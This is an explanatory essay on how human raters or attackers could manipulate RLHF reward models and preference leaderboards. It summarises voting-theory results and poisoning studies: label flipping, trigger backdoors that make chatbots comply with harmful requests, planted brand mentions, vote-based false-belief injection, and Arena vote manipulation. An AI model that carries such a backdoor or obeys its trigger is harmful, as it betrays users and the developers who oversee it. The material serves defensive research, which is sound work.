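A rater can learn the general procedure from Lambert's textbook and see typical comparisons in public datasets such as HH-RLHF, but neither includes the settings or data for the chatbot she is working on.

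### Lying without knowing the other votes

The third voter in the first Borda example preferred a > b > c > d and got a elected by reporting a > c > d > b. This worked because both other voters had ranked the candidates b > a > c > d. If one of them had instead voted b > c > d > a and the other c > b > d > a, an honest ballot would have elected b, her second choice, with seven points to c's six. The same false ballot would have elected c, her third choice, with seven points to b's five.

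*Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) studies a voter who lies only if the lie can't backfire. Such a lie, called a dominating manipulation, never gives her a worse winner than honesty would, whatever the other ballots might be given what she knows, and sometimes gives her a better one. The paper proves that a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no such lie under Borda, or under any rule that always elects a candidate who beats every other head to head. The same is true of every rule that awards points by position if there are enough other voters, and 18 are enough when there are five candidates.

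Under most rules, a voter who knows only who is currently winning still has no dominating manipulation. If she knows the current scores, however, she can see when her favourite is too far behind to win and switch to a candidate with a chance.

Between these extremes, a safe lie may exist but be hard to recognise. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia show that under Borda it is NP-hard to tell whether one exists, even if the voter knows all but four of the pairwise preferences in each ballot. With 20 candidates, that is about 2% of the 190 preferences in a ballot. In one of their constructions, one candidate could be in any of five places on each incomplete ballot. Twenty such ballots can be completed in about 95 trillion ways, and the voter has to know whether the lie would change the result in any of them. The problem is also NP-hard for Copeland and maximin, but is easy for plurality and veto. *Complexity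 of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) likewise finds that a few missing pairs are enough to make manipulation intractable under several rules where it is otherwise easy.

Dey distinguishes weak manipulation, where the manipulators' candidate has to win in at least one possible completion of the ballots, from strong manipulation, where she has to win in all of them. Missing information affects the difficulty of these two problems very differently.

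A rater is missing far more than 2% and so is closer to a voter who knows nothing, but the results for that voter rule out manipulation only by people who refuse to take any risk. A lie that would help in nine cases out of ten and hurt slightly in the tenth isn't a dominating manipulation, yet plenty of people would still tell it.

### Neural networks that learned to manipulate

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much a voter can gain on average when she knows only part of what she needs. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks of 26 sizes to cast one ballot under one of eight voting rules. The elections had three to six candidates and between 5 and 21 voters. Each network received the manipulator's own values for the candidates and one of six kinds of information:

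- how many voters rank each candidate first;
- the order of the candidates by that count, without the numbers;
- the margin in every head-to-head contest;
- the order of those margins by size;
- who wins each head-to-head contest, without the margins;
- who would win the election if everybody voted honestly.

The network then picked one of the possible rankings (720 with six candidates). Holliday and colleagues scored the choice by how much better the manipulator did than with an honest ballot, as a share of the gap between her best and worst candidates. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot and always submitted the best ranking.

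Borda resisted manipulation poorly. Networks could exploit it knowing only who wins each head-to-head contest, and knowing the margins helped them further. For most other rules, the margins added little.

Instant Runoff, the single-winner form of STV, resisted manipulation much better. An ideal manipulator can profit from it quite well, but networks with limited information mostly could not. When they knew only the honest winner, they achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain.

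The most resistant rules overall were Minimax (called maximin in earlier sections) and Split Cycle. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest victory in each cycle (such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a) and elects whoever is then undefeated. Networks given only the honest winner gained almost nothing from manipulating either rule or did worse than by voting honestly. One of the three models of the electorate places voters and candidates on a plane and has voters prefer candidates close to them. In that model, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating either rule, whatever information they had.

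In the other two models, sufficiently large networks learned to manipulate all eight rules from head-to-head results alone. One of the eight was Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores and is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. So a network could learn to manipulate a rule profitably even where computing an exact manipulation is hard in general.

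Borda's poor result is a concern for reward models, because pooled comparisons can rank answers as a Borda count would. Raters could also get the information the networks used, since anyone can estimate from a public set of comparisons which kind of answer usually beats which. However, the largest electorate had 21 voters, and the networks' share of the ideal gain fell as the number of candidates rose from three to six, which is far fewer than the number of answers a chatbot chooses among.

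Each network also trained on roughly 300,000 elections and the best ballots for each one, in batches of 512 over about 600 rounds on average. To learn the same way, a rater would have to watch the developer train a model many times, with her labels changed in each run.

### Not knowing the rule

All these manipulators know how the votes will be counted. Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, instead study a voter who knows every other ballot but not which of several rules will be used to count them. They ask whether she can cast an insincere ballot that is sure to help whichever rule applies, a safe one that might help and can't hurt, or one that is more likely to help than to hurt.

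With three candidates and four voters, some voter can gain by lying in 25% of all possible elections under Borda and in 15% under a version of Nanson's rule. If the voters don't know which of the two rules applies, no election contains a lie that is sure to help. Holliday and Pacuit prove that the same holds for three candidates and any larger number of voters. With seven voters, someone who intends to use plurality can reduce the share of elections containing a lie that is sure to help from 29% to 9% by leaving voters unsure whether the rule will be plurality or Instant Runoff.

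With four candidates, however, lies that are sure to help under both Borda and Nanson's rule reappear. Uncertainty about the rule can also make safe lies more common, because a lie that helps under one rule and makes no difference under the other still counts as safe. With three candidates and seven voters, a voter who is unsure whether the rule is Borda or Instant Runoff has a safe lie in more elections than one who knows the rule.

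Some lies work under almost any rule. In one of Holliday and Pacuit's elections, the ballots are as follows:

- a > b > c > d
- b > d > c > a
- c > a > b > d
- c > a > b > d

Ten of the eleven rules studied elect c. If the first voter instead submits b > d > c > a, b and c tie under all ten. She prefers b to c, so she gains without having to know which of the ten applies.

For a rater, the closest thing to an unknown voting rule is an unknown τ. In the example with four answers worth 10, 8, 1 and 0 to the rater, the lie lowered her result by about 0.9 points when τ = 1 and raised it by about 2 when τ = 0.1, so it is neither sure nor safe. If those were the only two possible values and she cared about her average result, lying would be the better choice whenever she thought τ = 0.1 had more than about a 31% chance. She could therefore decide with only a rough idea of how hard developers usually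 optimise.

### Flipping the comparisons that resemble the target

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much an attacker needs to know to change a reward model's scores. Their attacker can reverse a limited number of labels but can't change the answers. The goal is either to promote an outcome, so that the reward model scores it above as many others as possible, or to demote it. To make this difficult, they had the attacker promote the outcome that a model trained on the original labels scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest.

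The experiments used four kinds of data. The first was 30,000 pairs of chatbot answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, labelled for harmfulness and used with a reward model based on LLaMA-7B. The second and third came from simulated robots and Atari games, where each comparison is between two short stretches of behaviour. The fourth was Amazon reviews of household goods, compared in pairs with the review with the higher rating as the winner.

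They compared two types of attack. The more elaborate one temporarily treats labels as adjustable by any amount and calculates how a slight change in each would alter the trained model. It averages the results over several random starting points, because the attacker doesn't know which one the developer will use, and then flips the labels with the largest averages. The calculation involves the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is enormous for large networks. One way of approximating it took about 12 hours per attack on the Atari data, and no approximation was practical for the language model.

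In the simpler attack, an attacker who wants to promote an answer flips the comparisons in which the losing answer is most like it. To demote an answer, he flips those in which the winning answer is most like it. Wu and colleagues measured similarity in three ways, using the raw data, the features a model extracts, or the scores an honestly trained model gives.

A rater could do something similar by eye. If she wants the chatbot to give a certain answer about reactors, she can look for pairs where a response close to that answer would otherwise lose and mark it as the winner. Wu and colleagues are particularly concerned by how simple this is because raters are among the possible attackers.

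The table shows how well the best attack promoted its target.

| Data | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 5% | over 60% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker | 10% | just over 50% |
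| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The figure for chatbot answers is surprisingly low, since 0.3% of 30,000 comparisons is only about 90 labels. It comes from a single training run, because repeating the run would have cost too much. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figure largely to the dataset, which reuses a limited set of prompts and answers. If the target answer appears in many comparisons, the attacker can reverse much of the direct evidence about it by flipping a few dozen labels. If every answer in the dataset were different, the attacker would have to rely on the model generalising from similar answers.

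They also trained a language model on the poisoned rewards. Before the attack, it chose a randomly selected target response less than 1% of the time. That rose to 93% with 1% of labels flipped, and to 99% with 5% flipped. This is strong evidence that an attack on the reward model can change how the chatbot responds. But getting a chatbot to give one particular response to a prompt is a narrower aim than making it friendlier towards nuclear power.

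Neither attack was consistently better. The elaborate one did best at promoting targets for the simulated robots, while the simple one did clearly better on Amazon reviews with a neural network. On the Atari data they were about equally good at promotion, and the simple attack usually did better at demotion. For one robot, Hopper, the simple attack demoted the target almost every time after flipping 1% of labels. An attacker therefore couldn't predict from success on one dataset how likely the same method was to work on another.

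### How the attacks fared with less information

Wu and colleagues then hid the reward model's architecture from the attacker, who instead trained a surrogate model and chose his flips by their effect on it. On the simulated robots, these flips worked about as well as flips chosen with knowledge of the real architecture. On the Atari data, the best version of the elaborate attack first compressed each input to 20 numbers and attacked a surrogate that used only those numbers. This worked better than using features from a model with the real architecture.

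When the attacker could see and change only part of the dataset, his success declined, but fairly slowly. Wu and colleagues tested this on the robots and Atari games, not on chatbot answers.

These results suggest that hiding the architecture gives little protection. They are less informative about a rater who knows almost nothing about the data. The surrogates in the hidden-architecture tests learned from the same comparisons as the real model, and the partial datasets were samples of the real one. An outsider would have to train a surrogate on comparisons from another source, with different prompts, raters and guidelines. The labels for the robots also came from the simulator's score instead of from people, so they had none of the disagreement that makes human labels hard to predict.

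Kusaka and colleagues' less compute-intensive attack, which used features from before training, also suggests that an imperfect surrogate can be good enough. But that attacker, too, had the complete dataset.

### What the defences missed

Wu and colleagues tested their attacks against several existing defences. One removes comparisons whose internal representations look unusual. Another trains a model, removes the comparisons that fit it worst and trains again. A third, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and corrects for the noise statistically, so no single label has much influence. They tested a fourth, Meta-Sift, only outside the chatbot setting, because it needs too much repeated training for a language model.

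None of the three defences tried on chatbot answers had much effect, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of labels. ALIBI was the most useful elsewhere. On Amazon reviews with 10% of labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion from 100% to about 60% and that of demotion to about 40%. It also helped with two of the three robots. Removing badly fitting comparisons did little in most settings, even though this defence relied on knowing how many comparisons the attacker had flipped, which no real developer would know. It removed one and a half times that number.

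This failure probably occurs because the flips are concentrated. An isolated false label contradicts similar comparisons, so it fits the model badly. But if the attacker flips nearly every comparison involving answers like his target, the model learns the false preference. The few remaining honest labels then fit badly instead, and the defence may discard them as mistakes.

This explanation suggests that a single rater would find it hardest to get access to the comparisons she needs to flip. If she labels a random 1% of the comparisons, she will see about one of the 90 that the attacker flipped. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the work over many raters and taking a majority vote on each pair.

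### What a rater could reconstruct

A rater could try to estimate the missing information with a surrogate model trained on public comparisons. She could probably learn from it roughly which traits people usually prefer, and so which of her labels would go against the majority. But she couldn't learn how many other raters would label similar pairs, or how much weight the developer would give their labels.

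Access to the released chatbot can reveal more. If training reached the ideal policy, the formula for that policy can be rearranged to recover the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = τ × [log(p₁ / s₁) − log(p₂ / s₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities that the starting model gives the two answers, and p₁ and p₂ are the finished chatbot's. Suppose training lowered the probability of the sloppy pro-nuclear answer from 2% to 1% and raised that of the careful one from 4% to 8%. The first ratio is ½ and the second is 2, so the careful answer is about 1.4τ points ahead.

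This calculation requires both models' probabilities, which a rater can obtain if the developer publishes the weights of both. If she can only talk to the chatbot, she can ask it about energy policy many times and count how often it favours nuclear power. Either way, she learns the combined effect of everything the developer did, not just the effect of the human comparisons. She also learns only about the last round of training, whereas her labels will affect the next. Her position is a little like that of the networks that were told only who would win if everyone voted honestly, which did moderately well against Instant Runoff and gained almost nothing against Minimax.

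A rater who tried to learn by trial and error, lying in one round and checking the next release, would struggle to tell whether it had worked. Suppose her labels raised the share of pro-nuclear answers from 20% to 21%, a very large effect for one person. She would need about 13,000 answers from each version to distinguish that increase from chance. Even then, she couldn't tell whether her labels or some other change by the developer had caused it.

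### Opacity as protection and as cover

Without the hidden information, a rater can't forecast the effect of her labels, but a crude plan may not need a forecast. Suppose she finds 100 comparisons in which the pro-nuclear answer would otherwise lose, and marks it as the winner each time. If the two answers in each comparison differ by one unit in their support for nuclear power, her flips add up to a shift of 100 units on that feature, leaving aside the factor τ. On a feature that is just as likely to differ by one unit in either direction, the shifts mostly cancel, typically leaving about 10 units. So her flips mostly push in the direction she wants, even though she doesn't know what the other features are.

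Traits that tend to accompany the one she favours don't cancel out. If the pro-nuclear answers are on average 0.3 units shorter, her flips also favour brevity by a total of 30 units. She may not mind, and if she does, she can sometimes see the problem in the text and choose different pairs.

Ignorance is a greater obstacle to deciding whether the push is worth making. The nuclear rater also wants good answers, so she needs to know τ and which pairs come up in use to tell whether she will gain overall. Someone who cares only about support for nuclear power doesn't face this trade-off, but then her labels are sincere. The people who need the least information are therefore those with a single aim, either sincere raters with extreme views or attackers whose own preferences are irrelevant.

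The same opacity makes it hard for the developer to detect manipulation. Nobody can tell from a reward model's billions of parameters how it will score answers about nuclear power, whereas election officials can recount the ballots and say exactly how each one affected the totals. The developer could retrain the model without one rater's labels and compare the results, but it would first have to suspect that rater.

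Reviewing the labels by hand may not help much either, since a false label can look just like an unusual opinion, as Wu and colleagues point out. Their attacks also had little effect on the reward model's overall accuracy on test comparisons, particularly when few labels were flipped, because only a small share of the comparisons involved the target. They suggest that a developer might attribute even a drop of more than ten percent to ordinary disagreement and continue to trust the data.

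Keeping the training settings secret carries a different risk. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that a hiring committee's chair might reasonably keep members uncertain about the voting rule, but only if the chair has to fix the rule before seeing the ballots. Otherwise the chair could pick whichever rule elects his favourite. Similarly, a developer with secret settings can change them after the labels come in, train several models and release the one it prefers, and the raters would have no way of knowing.

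## How far a few raters can move a model trained on many comparisons

A rater who has chosen which false labels to give is still only one of the developer's raters. Her influence on the model depends on how many honest labels bear on the same question and what share of the labels she supplies.

### Labels on a single question

Suppose 1,000 people compare the careful answer about nuclear power with the sloppy one, and 600 prefer the careful answer. If the reward model is free to fit this pair exactly, it scores the careful answer ln(600/400), or about 0.41 points, higher. Flipping ten of the 600 votes changes the split to 590 against 410 and reduces the lead to about 0.36. It takes 100 flips to produce a tie and 101 to put the sloppy answer ahead.

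A 12 to 8 split among 20 labels gives the same percentage lead as a 600 to 400 split among 1,000, but flipping one of the 20 labels halves the lead and flipping three reverses it. Each flip moves the scores about 50 times as far as it would among 1,000 labels.

Flipping a label also changes the margin twice as much as adding one, because it takes a vote from one answer and gives it to the other. Someone who could only add labels to the original 1,000 would need to add 200 to produce a tie.

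Lies are also hard to notice when there are few raters. If 60% of all potential raters prefer the careful answer, a sample of 20 honest raters will still favour the sloppy one about 13% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 will practically never do so.

A pair of answers may get only one label. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a single annotator chose each prompt and ranked its two answers, as Rando and Tramèr point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). How far a few raters can move the scores on a given question then depends on how many comparisons are similar enough to influence them. There may be thousands of such comparisons on whether answers should be polite, but only a handful on how to store spent reactor fuel.

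### The share that one rater supplies

If 40 raters divide 100,000 comparisons equally, each labels 2,500, or 2.5%. Forty raters is a realistic number for an early project, since OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT in 2022. If 4,000 raters did the same work, each would label 25.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are about nuclear power, that honest raters would favor the careful answer 600 to 400, and that the developer assigns comparisons at random. Each of the 40 raters gets about 25 of the 1,000. A typical rater would honestly favor the careful answer in about 15 of hers, and flipping those labels lowers that answer's lead from 0.41 to 0.34 in log-odds. It takes seven raters doing this to reverse the lead.

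A coalition needs more than a sixth of the labels to overturn a 60–40 split against a sloppy answer, however large the dataset is. If the coalition supplies exactly a sixth and always picks the sloppy answer, its labels plus 40% of the remaining five sixths add up to half. More than a sixth means at least seven people in a team of 40 and 667 in a team of 4,000. The much lower square-root threshold from voting theory applies only where opinion is close to evenly divided.

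Rare questions are less exposed to a rater who can't choose which comparisons she rates. If 40 raters share the 20 comparisons on a rare question, each rates half a comparison on average. To reverse the result, one rater would have to get at least three of the 12 comparisons that the careful answer would have won, and the chance of that is about 0.3%. If the dataset covers 1,000 such questions, she could reverse about three on her own, but she couldn't choose which ones.

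A rater can have more influence if she can choose which questions to label, or if the developer chooses them for her. If three raters who know the subject label all the energy questions, each supplies a third of the labels on nuclear power, twice the share one rater needs to overturn the majority.

Equal shares are also the best case for the developer. If five of the 40 raters did half of all the work, each would supply 10%, and any two of them could overturn a 60–40 split. Shares may be even more unequal among ordinary users. Rando and Tramèr mention that developers might automatically train on feedback from chat interfaces with millions of untrusted users. One user's equal share of that feedback would be negligible, but a determined user can vote far more often than the rest.

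### Experiments with poisoned comparisons

Most experiments fix the percentage of comparisons that the attacker controls, not the number of raters. Four of them date from 2023 and 2024 and are history by now, as they used models that are several generations old:

- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a chatbot's answers longer by flipping labels, in the attack that Kusaka and colleagues later made cheaper.
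- Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Their trigger was a word that made the chatbot comply with harmful requests.
- Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model praise or criticise a target such as Coca Cola or Pfizer.
- Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tried to make 22 models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a prompt ended with a certain short question.

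*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make models express negative views of AI when the topic comes up, even if the user hasn't asked for an opinion. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images, trying, for example, to make them mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden.

| Study | Model (B = billion parameters) | Comparisons | Share poisoned | What the attacker could do | Effect |
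|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA, 7B | about 330,000 | 5% | Search the whole dataset and flip any label | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 | LLaMA-2, 7B and 13B | about 42,500 | 0.5% | Write prompts and label the replies | Reward model tends to prefer harmful replies after the trigger |
| | | | 5% | Same | Chatbot gives harmful replies after the trigger |
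| Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024 | FLAN-T5, 11B | 349,000 and 44,000 | 1% and 4.6% | Add pairs that contain his own replies | Success in 18 of 24 cases |
| Fu and colleagues, 2024 | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B | HH-RLHF, about 160,000 | 3% | Rewrite winning replies and add a trigger | Mentions rise by 1 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 2026 | Two language models | HH-RLHF | 10% | Supply pairs with a topic as the trigger | More negative replies, but only partial success |
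| Jian and Yang, 2026 | Several vision-language models | Pairs of answers about images | 2% | Alter images imperceptibly, knowing the model's starting weights | Up to 98% success |

The effect Wang and colleagues found is smaller than 73% suggests, because that figure counts any answer longer than the normally trained model's, even slightly. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

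The 1% figure for Baumgärtner and colleagues covers only part of their attack. The attacker's 3,500 pairs made up 1% of the reward model's data, but 2,000 of his replies also made up 5.1% of the examples that the language model learned to imitate before RLHF.

Fu and colleagues found that the same share of poisoned data can affect models very differently. With 3% of the data poisoned, mentions of the four targets rose by an average of less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Llama-2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model was much more vulnerable than the 13-billion one (67 points against 12), but in the Qwen-2.5 family the 14-billion model was more vulnerable than the 7-billion one (78 against 31). They also found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the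 effect, meaning a straight line when one of the two is on a logarithmic scale. They infer that even a small share can change behaviour dramatically.

For comparison, Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, studied an attacker who runs the training software and so controls the entire dataset. Their platform found the comparisons that involved hate speech and flipped between 25% and 100% of them. At 100%, a small reward model's accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 59.1%. As with the attacks by Wu and colleagues, overall accuracy was a poor measure of the damage.

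### Why the chatbot resists more than the reward model

Rando and Tramèr had to poison ten times as many comparisons to change the chatbot as to change the reward model. With 212 poisoned comparisons, the smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising the less harmful reply fell from 73% to 43% when the trigger was present, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts held steady. A chatbot trained with such a reward model still refused harmful requests. Chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters both began to comply when about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were poisoned.

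The difference comes from the last step of training, where the chatbot learns only from replies it writes itself. An attacker can make harmful replies score well, but those scores have no effect unless the chatbot writes such replies during this step. More poisoned comparisons help the attacker by raising the scores of harmful replies and by putting more prompts with the trigger into this step. The second effect depends on the developer reusing the raters' prompts, which Rando and Tramèr assume.

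The attacker could manage with 3% if the developer ran this stage over the data twice instead of once. Targeting a single topic, such as murder, also made 3% enough, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics.

Baumgärtner and colleagues observed the same bottleneck with a different training method. In each of three rounds, their language model wrote 32 replies to each prompt and learned to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. Picking the best of 32 amplifies a small preference. When the attacker wanted praise, his target appeared favourably in at least 95% of replies in ten of the 12 cases. Criticism was harder to produce, appearing in 3% of replies or fewer in five cases. From these results, Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can poison only the reward model will probably fail unless the unpoisoned language model already mentions his target in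 the way he wants in more than 5.3% of its replies.

The new experiments suggest that DPO has a similar gap. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, models trained with 10% poisoned pairs learned to give the poisoned reply a higher probability than its rival, but this only partly carried over to the replies they wrote. A model can give one reply a higher probability than another and still rarely write either.

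The nuclear rater has an easier task in this respect, because chatbots already write answers somewhat favourable to nuclear power, which the reward model can reinforce.

### Whether honest comparisons dilute the false ones

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many comparisons an attacker must add to an existing dataset to bring the trained policy within a chosen distance of a target policy. For both RLHF and DPO, with linear rewards and log-linear policies, they derive upper and lower bounds that depend on the size of the existing dataset.

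The larger the dataset, the more comparisons an attacker must add to shift the model, as an example with one feature shows. Suppose a reward model's only feature is support for nuclear power, and the two answers in each of 1,000 comparisons differ by one unit. The less supportive answer won 600 times, so training gives the feature a weight of −0.41. The attacker wants a weight of +0.1. At that weight, the existing comparisons give the training loss a total slope of about 125, which pushes the weight back down. Each added comparison that favours the supportive answer contributes a slope of 0.475 in the opposite direction, so he needs about 263. With 10,000 comparisons and the same split, the slope from the existing comparisons would be ten times as large, and he would need about 2,630.

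The attacker in this theory is very powerful because he has full knowledge of the setting and can produce pairs of answers whose features differ by any amount. If he adds pairs that differ by five units instead of one, each pushes with a slope of about 1.89, and he needs only about 66 of them. A rater who labels the pairs she is given can't choose how much the answers differ.

Other factors matter besides dataset size. The bounds for RLHF without a drift penalty depend on how the existing comparisons are spread over the features, so it is easier to push the model in a direction that those comparisons hardly cover or already favour. With the penalty, the bounds depend on its strength and on the gap between the target and the starting policy. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the starting policy under attack than RLHF does, and that this difference grows as the target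 gets further from the starting policy.

A finding from October 2025 seems to suggest the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

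They also fine-tuned a finished chatbot on example conversations, some of which showed it complying with harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The one-feature example suggests how both results can be true. If an attacker tries to change the weight on nuclear power, honest comparisons about nuclear power counteract the change. But no honest text contains a secret trigger, so clean data do very little to counteract what the model learns about it, and adding more clean data doesn't change that. An attacker who wants to shift a chatbot's views on a subject that many people have labelled has to overcome their honest comparisons, as in the nuclear power case.

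An attacker also supplies less with a label than with a poisoned document. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which covered pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the poisoned documents contained the text that the model should learn to produce. A label only ranks two existing answers, and in RLHF it affects the chatbot indirectly, by training the reward model that scores the chatbot's own attempts. So the figure of 250 is little guide to how many false labels a rater would need, even if she used a trigger.

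Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned preference data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Their backdoor was weaker when they trained the chatbot twice on a dataset with 3% poison than when they trained it once on a dataset with 5%, even though training twice exposed it to more poisoned prompts. This is weak evidence, because seeing the same prompts twice isn't the same as seeing twice as many different prompts, and they didn't vary the size of the dataset.

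### One user with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who is closer to an ordinary user. He can write prompts and vote replies up or down, but the model writes the replies. To get a false statement into the training data, he asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one when it appears. The random choice avoids the bottleneck described above. If the model never wrote the false statement, he would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, training could change little.

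The main experiments used 2,000 training examples, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for other people's feedback. Training used KTO, which learns from votes on single replies instead of comparisons. Hillel and colleagues then questioned the model without the random-choice prompt, as any other user would.

One test concerned the "wag", an imaginary animal. When the model had to choose between a statement that wags exist and one that they don't, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. This rose to 65% if the attacker added the question "What is a Wag?" to his prompts, and to 97% if he could write examples directly into the dataset. In the same kind of forced choice, the model's selection of false financial news rose from 34% to about 81%, and it chose insecure code over secure code 53% of the time. Its score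 on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks, but false claims about wags or the stock market didn't appear, even with 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, these claims appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already does than to make it contradict what it has learned.

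They also repeated the wag experiment with DPO. They call the effects comparable to those with KTO, but they report only 11% in forced choices and 5% in open-ended answers.

For a real product, it matters most whether the attack still works when other feedback dilutes the attacker's votes. The most diluted test mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, because ordinary feedback is unrelated to the attacker's claim and so doesn't counteract it. But a product might train on a million pieces of feedback, and 100 votes would then be 0.01% of the total, a hundredth of the lowest share they tested.

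These tests also used claims that nobody else was voting on. The wag is an extreme case of a rare question, with no honest labels at all. A user who wanted to change what a chatbot says about nuclear power would have to outweigh everyone else who votes on that subject.

Hillel and colleagues ran their training experiments on two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, and not on any deployed product. They used GPT-5 only to check that a stronger model would follow the random-choice prompt, and it wrote the false statement 43% of the time. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

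### From a free choice to an assigned batch

Wang and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator, but the attacker chooses which 5% of comparisons to flip from the whole dataset. Their method first finds the comparisons that favor the shorter answer. Among these, it keeps the ones where an honestly trained reward model gives the two answers the most similar scores, so that flipping them does little damage to safety. It then flips those with the largest difference in length.

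In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, a rater given a random batch of 2,500 would see only about 125 of the 5,000 that are most effective to flip. Flipping those 125 would poison 0.125% of the data instead of 5%.

She could partly make up the difference by flipping less suitable comparisons too. If the shorter answer won half of her 2,500, she has 1,250 labels to flip, or 1.25% of the data. But less selective flips have less effect. When Wang and colleagues flipped a random 5% of the comparisons that the shorter answer had won, the average answer grew to 74 tokens, compared with 86 for the chosen flips. The share of harmful answers also rose to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for the chosen flips and 7.4% without an attack. That makes the manipulation easier to notice. To flip a random 5%, a coalition would need to label about 10% of the data, or four batches.

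Wang and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a rater with only labels might want, because it targeted one kind of prompt. They flipped labels only on questions that began with "How", to make the chatbot give longer answers to those questions. When they chose which labels to flip, answers to such questions were longer than normal 70% of the time, compared with 54% for other prompts. When they flipped labels at random, the figures were 46% and 38%, so the attack mostly failed. The nuclear rater would target questions by subject instead of first word, but she can choose her flips only from the few relevant comparisons in her own batch.

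Wang and colleagues acknowledge that giving the attacker access to the whole dataset is a worst-case assumption, and suggest that future work limit that access to a small part of it.

Choosing which comparisons to poison mattered less for Rando and Tramèr's attacker. When he poisoned only the comparisons with the largest gap in harmfulness, he did slightly worse than with random ones at 0.5% of the data and somewhat better at 3%. His advantage came from writing the prompts, because the trigger works wherever he puts it. A random sample is also a reasonable approximation of one rater's batch, so these percentages can be converted into a number of raters more directly than the others.

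If 40 people had shared the 42,500 comparisons equally, each would have labelled about 1,060. One of them could have poisoned the reward model by corrupting a fifth of her batch. To change the chatbot, two of them would have had to corrupt their entire batches, ending every prompt they wrote with the same strange word.

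## Attacks on deployed aggregators and the checks against them

The poisoning experiments used research datasets, and nobody was trying to catch the attacker. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena or Arena, is a preference aggregator in public use. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, much as a developer fits a reward model, but it scores language models instead of single answers. The leaderboard based on these scores influences which models people use and which companies investors fund, so a company has a much stronger motive to cheat than a paid annotator does.

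A dishonest voter on Arena also has advantages that an annotator lacks. She writes her own prompts, can vote many times and can look up the current scores. According to its leaderboard policy, LMArena (2025) publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. But the voter doesn't choose which models she compares, and the site hides their names until she has voted.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

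*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how well this anonymity protects the ranking. For most of the 22 models studied, a simple classifier based on word counts identified a chosen model's replies with over 95% accuracy. The study used 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when he thinks he recognises the model he wants to promote.

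| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

If the site picks evenly among 129 models, the attacker's model appears in only about 1.6% of comparisons, so he submits far more prompts than votes.

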